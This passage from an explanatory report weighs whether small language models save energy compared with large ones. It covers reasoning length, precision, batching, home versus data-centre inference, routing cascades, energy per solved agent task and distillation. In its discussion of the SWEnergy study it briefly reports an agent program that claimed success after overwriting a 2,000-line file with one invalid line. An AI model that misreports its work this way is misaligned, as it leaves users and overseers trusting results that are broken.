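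This extra writing can cancel the energy a small model saves through its size. Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues (2026), in *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*, ran models with up to 7 billion parameters on a consumer graphics card, using 15 prompts that ranged from naming the capital of France to writing a tested Python function. The table compares two of these models. The token counts are approximate because they come from dividing energy per answer by energy per token.

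| | Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters, thinking | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters, no thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per token | 0.64 J | 2.48 J |
| Tokens per answer | About 3,500 | About 330 |
| Energy per answer | 2,244 J | 821 J |

The smaller model has about a ninth of the parameters but used 2.7 times as much energy per answer. It used a quarter as much energy per token but wrote about ten times as many tokens.

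Longer answers also use more energy in data centres. In *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (*Joule*, 2026), Felipe Oviedo and colleagues estimated that a query to a very large model uses 0.31 Wh when the median answer is 300 tokens. With a median of 5,000 tokens, which is common with reasoning models, their estimate rose to 3.91 Wh.

A service that handles a billion short requests a day would use about 0.7 GWh. If a tenth of those requests became long ones, Oviedo and colleagues calculate that the total would rise to 1.7 GWh, with the long requests using about 60% of the electricity. Longer answers can outweigh the savings from a smaller model. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a short request takes 0.09 Wh with a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.39 Wh with a 405-billion-parameter one. If energy rises in proportion to length, the smaller model would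 use about 1.5 Wh to write 5,000 tokens, nearly four times what the larger one uses for a short answer.

Long inputs have a similar effect. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, derived a formula for the energy of a request from the arithmetic and memory traffic it requires. On 13 dense models, its predictions were off by 12% on average. They applied it to agents, whose typical inputs have grown to about 68,000 tokens, and found that an agent's request takes 13 times as much energy as an ordinary one. Saving and reusing the work already done on repeated text lowers this to 4.8 times. Most of the remaining energy goes into repeatedly reading the stored results for the text so far.

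This probably limits how much energy small models can save inside agents. The formula implies that the energy for reading new text grows with the square of a model's width, which is the number of values it uses to represent each token. The parameter count also grows roughly with the square of the width, but the size of the notes grows only in proportion to it. Halving the width therefore removes about three quarters of the parameters but only half of the notes.

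Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising with the number of reasoning tokens allowed, but accuracy per joule peaked at an intermediate allowance and was up to three times lower at the extremes.

### Precision and hardware

Lowering a model's precision makes it smaller in memory without removing any parameters. Yang and Armour compared 28 pairs of BF16 and FP8 versions released by the models' own developers. The FP8 versions used 27% less energy on average and saved energy in all but one pair, while the median score fell by only 0.15 points. Downloading an FP8 version can therefore save about a quarter of the chips' electricity, unless the developer already supplies the model at low precision.

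When Yang and Armour ran the same configurations on four platforms, the amount of energy used varied, but the models' ranking hardly changed. The rank correlations were 0.99, and nearly the same models were on the frontier each time. A pair of older workstation cards used about twice as much energy as the newest workstation card. This gives some support to da Silva Barros and colleagues' decision to compare models on one machine and apply the ratios elsewhere, at least for machines that are equally busy.

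Which components are measured matters as much as which chip is used. Nvidia's GB10, a small desktop chip, seemed to need 0.61 times as much energy as the workstation card. When Yang and Armour included the GB10's processor and memory, the ratio rose to 1.03, so the saving disappeared.

### Estimating closed models

The models most people use are closed, so outsiders can't measure their energy use directly. According to Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026), no AI company has published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another. In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group released the method behind its CLEER Dashboard, which provides estimates of these missing figures.

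The group first measured more than 20 open models, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 test runs. It varied the hardware, the batch size and how it divided each model among chips. It then matched each closed model to the open models with the most similar observed performance, and used their measured power to estimate the closed model's energy. It couldn't do this for Gemini, which runs on Google's own chips, so it started from Google's published energy figures.

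The largest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Opus and Sol, used nearly four times as much energy on average as the smaller Haiku and Terra. The Sustainable AI Group gave every model the same number of tokens to process, so the difference reflects energy per token and does not account for any tendency of one model to write more than another.

The estimate compares product ranges, not parameter counts. It depends on how closely the open models resemble the closed ones, and on how fully the companies use their chips, which outsiders can't observe. Boris Gamazaychikov, the group's chief executive, told Heatmap that he hopes companies that disagree with the results will publish their own data.

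How people use a model affects its energy use more than which of the two sizes they pick. With the same model, a typical agent session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat. An agent session with the smaller model would therefore use about seven times as much energy as a chat with the larger one.

Price and release date are unreliable guides to a model's energy efficiency. The cheaper model had the higher estimated energy use in about a fifth of the group's head-to-head comparisons. Newer models weren't noticeably more efficient, and Yang and Armour found no clear trend in energy per point scored among open models either.

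### A small model at home or a large one in a data centre

A home computer running a small model serves only one person, so it may not be as clear a case of sobriety as it looks. The table compares the energy different models use per token written. The data-centre rows are converted from per-request figures that Oviedo and colleagues collected from two other research teams and, where necessary, adjusted to the same precision.

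| Model | Where it runs | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | Consumer graphics card, one user (Zähl and colleagues) | 0.27 J |
| 7 billion | The same card, one user (Zähl and colleagues) | 2.5 J |
| 27 billion | Mac Studio desktop, one user (Adolf) | Up to 15 J |
| 70 billion | Busy data-centre chips (Oviedo and colleagues) | 0.4–0.6 J |
| 405 billion | Busy data-centre chips (Oviedo and colleagues) | 2.1–2.5 J |

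A 7-billion-parameter model running at home uses four to six times as much energy per token as a 70-billion-parameter model in a busy data centre, and about as much as a 405-billion-parameter model there. Only the very smallest home models use less than the 70-billion-parameter model. The data-centre figures leave out host computers, cooling and idle machines, which would multiply them by 1.7 if Google's ratio applies. The home figures also leave out the rest of the computer.

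Adolf's figure for the Mac is an upper limit because it is based on the machine's peak power and a model at full 16-bit precision. At 15 J per token, a 500-token answer takes about 2 Wh. Adolf expects 4-bit precision to cut the energy per token three- to fourfold, which would bring the answer down to 0.5–0.7 Wh. That is still more than the 0.34 Wh Altman gave for an average ChatGPT query.

The main reason for the gap is batching. Yang and Armour reran seven configurations on their eight-chip server with only one request at a time. The server produced tokens at about an eleventh of the speed but still drew two thirds of the power, so the energy per token was 6.6 times higher on average, with a range of 2.9 to 18.5 times. The desktop GB10 roughly matched the workstation card when both had full batches, so home hardware can be efficient if it handles enough requests at once.

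Batching also explains why published figures for the same model can differ widely. The AI Energy Score, a public ranking that tests one request at a time, gives about 1 Wh per request for Llama 3.1 70B, after an adjustment for precision. Measurements with batching give 0.04 to 0.05 Wh. The lower figures are a better guide to the energy a large public service uses per request, and the higher one is closer to what a server uses when handling a single request.

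Some researchers conclude that local machines use less energy, but in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) the result depends on the comparison. The paper tested very large open models on a Mac Studio, which used an estimated 3.7 to 6.4 times as much energy per query as a shared cloud service. The Mac used about half as much as a server that a company buys for itself and keeps busy only 30% of the time (an estimated 19 Wh against 37 Wh), because the server draws about 2,500 watts when idle and the Mac draws 25.

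The two figures in that second comparison are wrong, although the conclusion survives. The formula given for the server comes to 16 Wh, not 37:

(0.3 × 5,600 W + 0.7 × 2,500 W) × 5 s / 3,600 / 0.3 ≈ 16 Wh

The 19 Wh for the Mac assumes that it draws full power even when idle. Treating it in the same way as the server gives

(0.3 × 140 W + 0.7 × 25 W) × 150 s / 3,600 / 0.3 ≈ 8 Wh

So the Mac still uses about half as much energy as the server. But the calculation assumes that the server handles only one query every five seconds, and *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* acknowledges that better software could make the server two to four times faster. If its speed doubled, and the company bought fewer servers so that each stayed 30% busy, the Mac and the server would use about the same amount of energy.

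Vinjam and Narukulla (2026), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, make a much larger claim. They calculate that moving the AI requests of a billion daily users from data centres to personal and office machines would save 19 TWh a year. One of their data-centre figures starts from a chip that 32 people share, which comes to 0.10 Wh per query for each person. They then multiply this by 32 again to get 3.3 Wh, and compare the result with 0.52 Wh on a laptop chip. (They print the unit as milliwatt-hours, but their power and time figures give watt-hours.)

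Per person, the laptop uses five times as much energy as the shared chip. Vinjam and Narukulla assume about 11 trillion queries a year, for which the data centre would need 1.1 TWh and the laptops 5.7 TWh. Adding Google's overhead would raise the data centre's total to about 1.9 TWh, so moving everyone to laptops would still increase electricity use. They have a better case for office workstations. By their figures, if ten people used one at once, each query would take about 0.08 Wh, because sharing a chip saves energy in an office too.

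Home users can also waste energy between requests. In the tests by Zähl and colleagues, the graphics card drew about 20 watts while it kept the 7-billion-parameter model ready. That is 480 Wh over a day, about as much as it takes to generate 2,100 answers, though the card would draw some of that power whenever the computer was on.

Running a model that is too large for the chip's memory uses even more energy. Yang and Armour ran two large models on a single chip, with more than half of their parameters in the computer's slower main memory. Each token took 1.8 to 7.2 times the energy they would have expected if all the parameters had fitted in the chip's memory.

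### Which kinds of "small" save energy

One way to compare a small model with a large one is to start with their energy per token on equally busy chips, then multiply by the effects of longer answers and a less busy chip. The table shows this calculation for a small model that needs a quarter as much energy per token, as in the CLEER estimate. The results are only illustrations because the factors of 3.7 for thinking and 6.6 for serving one request at a time are Yang and Armour's averages for open models.

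| How the small model runs | Calculation | Energy compared with the large model |
|---|---|---|
| In a busy data centre, without thinking | 0.25 | 25% |
| In a busy data centre, with thinking | 0.25 × 3.7 | 93% |
| One request at a time, without thinking | 0.25 × 6.6 | 165% |
| One request at a time, with thinking | 0.25 × 3.7 × 6.6 | 611% |

In this comparison, the large model runs without reasoning in a busy data centre. If it also uses reasoning, or also serves only one person, the small model again uses less energy.

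A small model saves energy most reliably when it has few active parameters, writes answers about as long as a larger model's, and runs on a chip shared by many users. The total number of parameters matters less, as gpt-oss-120b shows. Lower precision saves about another quarter of the energy with almost no loss of quality. Specialised models can save the most when the answer is one of a few fixed labels, so the company that sorts its emails by subject should try a classifier like BERT before a small chatbot.

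Da Silva Barros and colleagues' 27.8% saving depends on the conditions in the first row of the table. Providers can come close to those conditions by moving requests to a smaller model inside their own data centres. People who leave a busy service to run a small model alone at home should expect a much smaller saving, and often an increase in energy use.

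## When a smaller model is good enough

A small model saves energy only when people can use its answers. If an answer is wrong and someone has to ask the large model as well, the request takes more energy than using the large model alone. The saving therefore depends on how often the small model's answers are good enough and on whether people notice when they aren't.

### Meeting a requirement or coming close to the best

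A model is sufficient for a task if it meets a requirement that someone set before looking at the scores, such as putting at least 90% of emails in the right folder. Da Silva Barros and colleagues' 5% rule compares models with each other rather than with what the user needs.

The two rules can disagree. If the best model completes 48% of a set of programming tasks, one that completes 46% is within 5% of it, but neither is sufficient for a company that needs most of the tasks done. If the best model completes 95% and the company needs 70%, a model 20 points behind is sufficient. A fixed requirement also gets easier to meet as small models improve, whereas staying within 5% of the best gets harder whenever a developer releases a better large model.

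The same gap in scores can be trivial or serious. Suppose a large model is right 99% of the time and a small one 94%.

| Task | Large model (99%) | Small model (94%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting 1,000 emails | 10 in the wrong folder | 60 in the wrong folder |
| Reading scans of 1,000 patients with a tumour | 10 tumours missed | 60 tumours missed |
| Finishing a 20-step job in which every step must be right | 82% of jobs finished | 29% of jobs finished |

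Misplacing fifty more emails wastes a few minutes of someone's time, but missing fifty more tumours could lead to deaths. Even so, a small network trained only on scans may read them better than a giant chatbot. In the 20-step job, errors compound, so a five-point gap in accuracy per step (99% against 94%) becomes a 53-point gap per job (0.99^20 = 0.82 against 0.94^20 = 0.29).

### How many requests small models can answer

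In *Intelligence per Watt* (2025, since revised), Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues tested how many requests could move from large data-centre models to models that fit on a desktop computer. Of the million or so requests they collected, half were real ChatGPT messages from WildChat, a public collection, and nearly all the rest came from NaturalReasoning, a dataset made up mostly of science, mathematics and computing problems. They added 38,500 exam questions. The main test covered only single questions, with no follow-ups, agents or very long documents.

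The researchers ran more than 20 "local" models, which they defined as using at most 20 billion parameters at a time. This includes gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters in total. For questions with a known answer, they checked whether the model got it right. For chat messages, another language model compared the local model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and a win or tie counted as a success. This comparison doesn't measure whether the reply satisfied the person who asked.

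"Intelligence per Watt" reports that local models can answer 88.7% of the requests it tested, counting a request as answered if any of the 20 or more models succeeded. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, answered 71.3%. To reach 88.7%, a system would have to pick in advance a model that would be right for each request.

Trying many models also inflates the figure through luck. Some of the exam questions have ten options. If 20 models guessed at random on one of these, at least one would be right 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20). Real models do better than random guessing and tend to make the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller in practice. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge the effect, since their pool of local models scored 88.3% on the NaturalReasoning questions, against 82.9% for a pool of three frontier models.

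Whether a smaller model is good enough depends heavily on the kind of request. The best local model succeeded on 88.9% of the chat messages and 64.9% of the reasoning questions. In architecture and engineering, at least one local model could handle about 99% of the chat messages but only about 41% of the reasoning questions.

The best local model answered 23.2% of the same requests in 2023, 48.7% in 2024 and 71.3% in 2025. The share is probably higher now, although people also use AI for harder work, including agents.

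The paper's title refers to accuracy divided by power, which rose 5.3-fold in those two years. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. This measure can mislead about electricity use because it ignores how long the work takes. On a set of terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands into a computer, an Apple desktop running the MiniMax-M2.5 model drew 295 watts and a server with eight data-centre chips drew 1,151. The desktop achieved 3.7 times as much accuracy per watt, but took eleven times as long and used 2.9 times as much energy.

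### The simulated savings from routing

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also estimated how much energy could be saved by automatically routing each request to a small or a large model. They simulated a day with 80.2 million requests. A router sent each one either to one of four small models on an Apple desktop or to Qwen3-235B on a data-centre chip that served 16 requests at once. They compared the energy use with that of sending every request to Qwen3-235B.

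| Router | Energy saved |
|---|---|
| Always picks the right model | 80.4% |
| Picks the right model 80% of the time | 64.3% |
| Picks the right model 60% of the time | 48.4% |

The savings for the imperfect routers are almost exactly the ideal saving multiplied by the router's accuracy (0.8 × 80.4% = 64.3%), because the simulation sends every misrouted request to the large model. Such a mistake misses an energy saving but never causes a wrong answer. A real router also sends some hard questions to a model that can't answer them.

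The ideal saving looks too high. In the simulation, small models handle 80.7% of the requests and Qwen3-235B handles the other 19.3%. If the requests sent to Qwen3-235B used an average amount of energy, they would account for 19.3% of the original total. Total energy after routing is 19.6% of the original, which leaves 0.3% for the small models, so they would have to use less than 1% as much energy per request as Qwen3-235B.

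The paper's measurements make that hard to believe. Dividing a model's accuracy by its accuracy per joule gives its energy per request. Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, uses about 15,100 J per request on the Apple desktop and 548 J on a data-centre chip serving 64 requests at once. The more accurate gpt-oss-120b uses about 540 J on the same chip under the same load. The study is therefore better evidence of how often a small model is good enough than of how much energy people would save by running one at home.

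### The small-first rule

A simple way to use a small model without predicting anything is to try it first and pass the request to the large model only if the answer fails. Engineers call this a cascade. Let e be the energy the small model uses for a request, E the energy the large one uses, and p the probability that the small model succeeds. Every request takes e, and a share 1 − p also takes E, so

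expected energy = e + (1 − p)E

Trying a small model first and passing its failures to a large one saves energy when the small model's success rate is greater than the ratio of its energy per request to the large model's. If the small model uses a quarter of the large one's energy, it has to succeed on more than a quarter of requests. If it succeeds on 65%, the expected energy is 0.25E + 0.35E = 0.60E, where E is the large model's energy per request, a saving of 40%. A perfect router would save 49%, because it would send the requests that the small model can't answer straight to the large one.

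The formula treats all requests as equally long, but the requests a small model fails on often need long answers. Suppose the 35% that fail take three times as much energy as the others on either model. Sending everything to the large model then takes 0.65 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.70 units. Trying the small model first takes 0.25 × 1.70 + 1.05 = 1.48 units, so the saving falls from 40% to 13%.

It also assumes that someone notices every failure and that noticing takes no energy. The table changes one assumption at a time, keeping e = 0.25E and p = 0.65.

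| Situation | Calculation | Energy compared with always using the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, free checking | 0.25 + 0.35 | 60% |
| Each check uses a fifth of the large model's energy | 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.35 | 80% |
| The check rejects a tenth of the good answers | 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.065 | 67% |
| The check misses a fifth of the bad answers | 0.25 + 0.28 | 53% |
| The small model gets a second try, as likely to succeed as the first | 0.25 + 0.0875 + 0.1225 | 46% |
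| The small model gets a second try and repeats its mistake | 0.25 + 0.0875 + 0.35 | 69% |

When checks fail to catch the small model's wrong answers, fewer requests go to the large model and the energy figure looks better. But 7% of users then receive one of those wrong answers. A company that reports only the energy it saved would be rewarded for careless checking.

Some answers are easy to check with a program, which can test whether a form is complete, a column of figures adds up, or code runs. But a weak test can miss most failures. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) gave coding agents 119 engineering tasks from scientific software. DeepSeek-V4-flash, one of the lighter models, scored 98% on the public tests but solved 24% of the tasks when the benchmark's private tests were included. A cascade that relied on the public tests would have kept nearly all of the model's faulty solutions.

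A second try is worth its energy only if it succeeds more than e/E of the time, which is 25% in the example. A small model that has just failed a request is less likely to succeed on it than on an average request, so the benefit is usually smaller than in the most favourable row of the table. *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies* (2026) measured a related method, majority voting, in which a model answers several times and the most common answer is chosen. Across five language models, majority voting used more energy for a negligible gain in accuracy.

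### Routers measured on real models

Measured savings are smaller than simulated ones, and some routers do worse than a well-chosen single model. In *Measured Joules, Learned Routes*, Siddiqui, Rojas and colleagues (2026) ran nine open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on about 3,000 questions from seven benchmarks and recorded the energy the chip used for each answer. They then compared ways of choosing a model on 913 questions they had not used to train the routers.

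| How the model is chosen | Correct answers | Energy per question |
|---|---|---|
| Always the smallest | 18.9% | 92 J |
| Always Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters | 64.0% | 282 J |
| The researchers' own trained router | 60.9% | 1,692 J |
| A router that picks what worked on similar questions | 79.0% | 3,698 J |
| Always a model labelled "medium" | 79.1% | 4,128 J |
| Always the largest | 73.5% | 5,112 J |

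The best router used 28% less energy than the largest model and answered more questions correctly. But the "medium" model alone would have saved 19% and matched the router's accuracy, so most of the gain came from not using the largest model. Siddiqui and colleagues' own router did worse than the 7-billion-parameter model alone and used six times the energy. They argue that the smaller model would still be a poor choice for anyone who needs all seven kinds of answer, because it solved only 26% of one benchmark's reasoning puzzles. The energy figures leave out the routers' own consumption.

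In their data, energy use also varies widely between requests. One benchmark of competition mathematics made up 13% of the questions but more than half of the energy that two of their trained routers used. Energy use can also vary widely between models on a single easy question. When asked for the average of three guesses about a jar of jelly beans, a model with 0.5 billion parameters used 82 J to answer correctly, while a reasoning model with 8 billion used 2,864 J. A different 8-billion-parameter model used 638 J and answered incorrectly.

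Small-first systems save little energy when the two models are close in size. *Signed Rescue Routing* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The small model answered 61.8% correctly and took 12.8 milliseconds per question, while the large one answered 68.9% correctly and took 19.6. If energy is proportional to time, the small model uses 65% as much energy per question as the large one (e/E = 0.65), so the cascade saves energy only if it passes fewer than 35% of questions to the large model. On that assumption, the cascade used 10% less energy than the large model alone when it passed on a quarter of questions, and scored 67.6%. When it passed on half, it used 15% more and scored 69.4%.

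That 69.4% is higher than the large model's score because the large model does worse on some questions. The 8-billion-parameter model corrected the smaller one's mistake on 12.4% of the questions but replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 5.3%. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their router to predict whether the large model would improve the answer. This router did better than one that predicted only whether the small model was wrong, because passing on a question that both models get wrong wastes energy.

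Fixed overheads can also reduce the saving. In *Choosing to Be Green*, Cruciani and Verdecchia built a cascade for recognising handwritten digits, with a tiny decision tree in front of a neural network. The tree used about 0.3% as much energy as the network and handled 65% of the digits, so the formula predicts a saving of about 65%. The measured saving was 21%, and accuracy fell from 98% to 92%. The network probably takes almost as long to process a few images as many, so giving it fewer saved little. Data centres could have the same problem if a large model's chips stay switched on while small models do most of its work.

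### Energy per solved task

Siraj and Barbati compared agents by the energy of each completed task, including failed attempts. Where researchers have measured how often an agent succeeds, that is

energy per solved task = average energy per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

The table applies this to open-weight models on three tests. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent has to repair real faults in open-source software. GAIA has questions that need tools and several steps, and TerminalBench has the terminal tasks mentioned above. Rows for different tests are not comparable, because the hardware and difficulty differ.

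| Test | Model | Solved | Energy per attempt | Energy per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | Qwen-3, 1.7 billion parameters | 4% | 58 Wh | 1,447 Wh |
| SWE-bench Verified, all tasks | Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion | 18.8% | About 3 Wh | About 16 Wh |
| GAIA | Qwen3, 30 billion | 8.6% | 0.28 Wh | 3.2 Wh |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.5 | 16.4% | 2.0 Wh | 12.4 Wh |
| TerminalBench | gpt-oss-120b | 30.4% | 0.86 Wh | 2.8 Wh |
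| TerminalBench | MiniMax-M2.5 | 39.7% | 0.64 Wh | 1.6 Wh |

The first row comes from *SWEnergy* (Tripathy, Harshit and Vaidhyanathan, 2025), which tested two models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, in four popular agent programs. Seven of the eight combinations solved no tasks. The other solved two out of 50 on average, and used as much electricity per solved task as about 6,000 median Gemini prompts.

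The program that used the least energy consumed about 23 kJ (6 Wh) per attempt, a ninth as much as the successful one, but it solved no tasks, so its energy per solved task is infinite. Tripathy and colleagues found that the small models repeated the same failing command or filled their memory with search results, and the agent software didn't stop them. One program reported success after replacing a 2,000-line file with a single invalid line. The researchers conclude that developers can't simply put a small model into an agent designed for a large one. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones of the same size would probably do better.

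The second row comes from *AgentStop* (2026), which reports the energy of a failed run and assumes that a successful run takes about as much. Qwen3-Coder used about a ninetieth as much energy per solved task as the model in the first row, although it has about 18 times as many parameters. It activates only about 3 billion of them at a time and solves far more tasks. Most of the energy in a run goes into the first ten steps, so *AgentStop* recommends detecting hopeless runs early.

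The GAIA and TerminalBench rows use Saad-Falcon and colleagues' measurements on data-centre chips. On GAIA, the small Qwen3 used about a quarter as much energy per solved task as MiniMax-M2.5 but solved only about half as many tasks. On TerminalBench, MiniMax-M2.5 solved more tasks and used less energy for each. The reported times of only a few seconds per task are very short for agents, so the ratios between models are more reliable than the watt-hours. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call these tests a sanity check because they cover only 245 tasks.

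A model can use little energy per solved task and still not be good enough. One that fails 91% of GAIA questions is of little use to someone who needs a particular question answered. But the low energy figure is useful to someone who can pass the failures on to a better model.

The agent software can matter as much as the model. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared several ways of organising models for software development. A model without agent software used the least energy in 11 of 15 combinations of task and hardware, and a team of agents never did. Small models are also better suited to narrower coding work. *Green AI: Cost of LLM-Based Code Completion* (2026, unrelated to the 2020 paper *Green AI*) tested models that suggest code as a programmer types. Small, low-precision models were often as accurate as larger, full-precision ones and used much less energy. Giving the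 models more of the surrounding code always raised the energy per token, often without improving the suggestions much.

### Amazon's Ergo, a cheaper model that isn't small

Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released on December 1, 2026, shows how much the task determines whether a smaller model is good enough. Amazon (2026) tested it against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, one of the best models on the market, and published these scores.

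| Test | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| FMR-Bench, Amazon's own software tasks | 65.4% | 85.3% |
| DeepSWE, software engineering | 74.2% | 71.3% |
| Terminal-Bench Science, scientific computing | 21.3% | 61.2% |

According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo achieved its result on Amazon's own test at a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5. If the small-first rule is applied to money instead of energy, a company that tried Ergo first and passed its failures to Opus would spend 0.1 + 0.346 = 0.45 of the cost of using Opus alone, a saving of 55%, provided that its tests caught every failure. On Terminal-Bench Science, the company would save only 11% at the same price ratio.

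The price ratio also varies from job to job. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the developer Adam Bien used each model once to turn a podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary. Ergo cost $0.21 to $0.35 and Opus $1.04, so Ergo was three to five times cheaper, not ten. Its price per token was much lower, but it wrote 23% more tokens, mostly in hidden reasoning. If that ratio held on Terminal-Bench Science, trying Ergo first would cost between 1% less and 12% more than using Opus for everything. Both models chose the same title, but Ergo supplied 20 verified links and Opus 32, so whether Ergo was good enough depends on how many links the page needs.

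Price is only a rough guide to energy use, because it also covers the chips, the staff and the seller's profit. If half of Opus's price were profit and Amazon sold Ergo at cost, a tenfold difference in price would mean at most a fivefold difference in energy. Ergo isn't a small model either, with 1.1 trillion parameters according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026). A company that chose Ergo over Opus would accept lower scores on some tasks to save money, but might not save electricity.

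### Tasks that small models can't do yet

On some tasks no small model comes close to a useful score:

- **Scientific computing:** Inkling 2 Small, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, was only four points behind Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE in Amazon's tests. On Terminal-Bench Science it scored 2.9% against 61.2%.
- **Engineering work in scientific software:** The best model in *SWE-bench Science*, Claude Opus 5, solved 48% of the tasks, and the lighter models solved about 24%. For anyone who needs dependable results, even the largest models fall short.
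- **Repairing real software with a very small model:** Models with 4 billion parameters or fewer solved almost nothing in the *SWEnergy* tests.
- **Technical reasoning:** None of the local models in *Intelligence per Watt* could answer about 59% of the architecture and engineering questions that needed reasoning.
- **Research mathematics:** The Navier–Stokes result took thousands of agents running on a model that OpenAI had not released.

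Trying a small model first on such tasks wastes energy. If Inkling 2 Small used a tenth of the energy of Opus 5.5, a cascade on Terminal-Bench Science would use 7% more than Opus alone (0.10 + 0.97 = 1.07). But the list of such tasks changes as models improve. Opus 4.8, one of the strongest models of the previous generation, scored 9.0% on the same test, less than half of Ergo's 21.3%.

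## Whether small models depend on large ones

Small models keep getting better partly because developers train them on text generated by large models. Critics of "small is sufficient" argue that if companies stopped building larger models, the small ones would soon stop improving. On this view, someone who saves energy by choosing a small model still relies on the electricity used to train a large one.

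### How a large model teaches a small one

In strict distillation, a small "student" model learns to copy the probabilities that a large "teacher" gives to every possible next token. After "I really like", the teacher might give 30% to "chocolate", 10% to "music" and almost nothing to "gravel", and the student learns all of these numbers instead of a single right answer. Most people now also use "distillation" for a simpler method, in which the student trains on many answers written by the teacher. This needs no access to the teacher's parameters, so a company can use it on a competitor's model.

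The Chinese company DeepSeek documented the simpler method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It worked as follows:

1. DeepSeek trained R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, mainly by reinforcement learning. The model attempted problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and a program rewarded it for correct answers.
2. DeepSeek collected 800,000 samples of R1's output, including the reasoning. At about 5,000 tokens each, that is 4 billion tokens.
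3. It took six smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Their developers had already pretrained them.
4. It trained each of them further on R1's answers, adjusting the parameters so that the model gave a higher probability to each token R1 had written. The students had no reinforcement learning of their own.

To find out how much the teacher contributed, DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, without any of R1's answers.

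| Test | 32 billion parameters, no teacher | 32 billion parameters, distilled | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH, easier mathematics problems | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

On the competition problems, distillation closed more than three quarters of the gap between the small model and R1. At six operations per parameter per token, one pass through the 4 billion tokens takes the 32-billion-parameter student about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a five-thousandth of the 4 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI estimates for R1.

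This is good evidence for the objection, though it comes from one company and one training recipe. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters failed because the models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. But *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning alone, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version. Alibaba had released the Qwen model before the first reasoning model came out, so it could not have learned from one. Small models can therefore improve without a reasoning teacher, but the distilled Qwen model of the same size, which had a newer starting point, scored 55.5%.

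Distillation works less well as the student shrinks. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME, three times GPT-4o's score, but only 33.8% on the science questions, well below GPT-4o's 49.9%. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), OpenAI's "mini" models also tend to do worse on tests that require a lot of knowledge. In it, Anson Ho writes that he would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities, and guesses that distillation cuts computation several-fold when those abilities have to be preserved.

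A student may also learn to write long answers from its teacher. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o's whole response averaged 711. A student trained on text like R1's will probably write long answers, which would offset some of the energy saved by its smaller size.

### How far behind small models are

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models overall with the best open models that fit on a single gaming graphics card, which then meant up to about 40 billion parameters. It fitted a trend line to each group's scores and found that the small models were about seven months behind on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, six months behind on a combined index, and twelve months behind in votes by people comparing answers. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks,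 so the lag in real use may be longer.

Two examples from its data show how quickly size requirements can fall. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Epoch AI lists at 1.8 trillion parameters, scored 31% on GPQA. Ten months later, Microsoft's Phi 3 Medium scored 33% with 14 billion parameters. In May 2025, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from an updated R1 scored 61%, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had seven months earlier.

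Estimates for open-weight models of any size are more recent but less informative about small models, since some of the leading ones have a trillion parameters. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January. Its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity skills in October 2026 and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly in September.

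Models can score highly before they become useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) remark in *Are Open Models Catching Up* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas newer open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. The AI newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

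A short lag doesn't prove that small models depend on large ones, because the same research advances could improve both. It does suggest that if companies stopped building larger models, small ones would probably keep closing the gap for a while, perhaps a year or more, by learning from existing large models. After that, progress would have to come from better methods, which have been improving quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. But some of that improvement may come from training on other models' output, and researchers often need large experiments to find better methods.

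### The energy of a frontier training run

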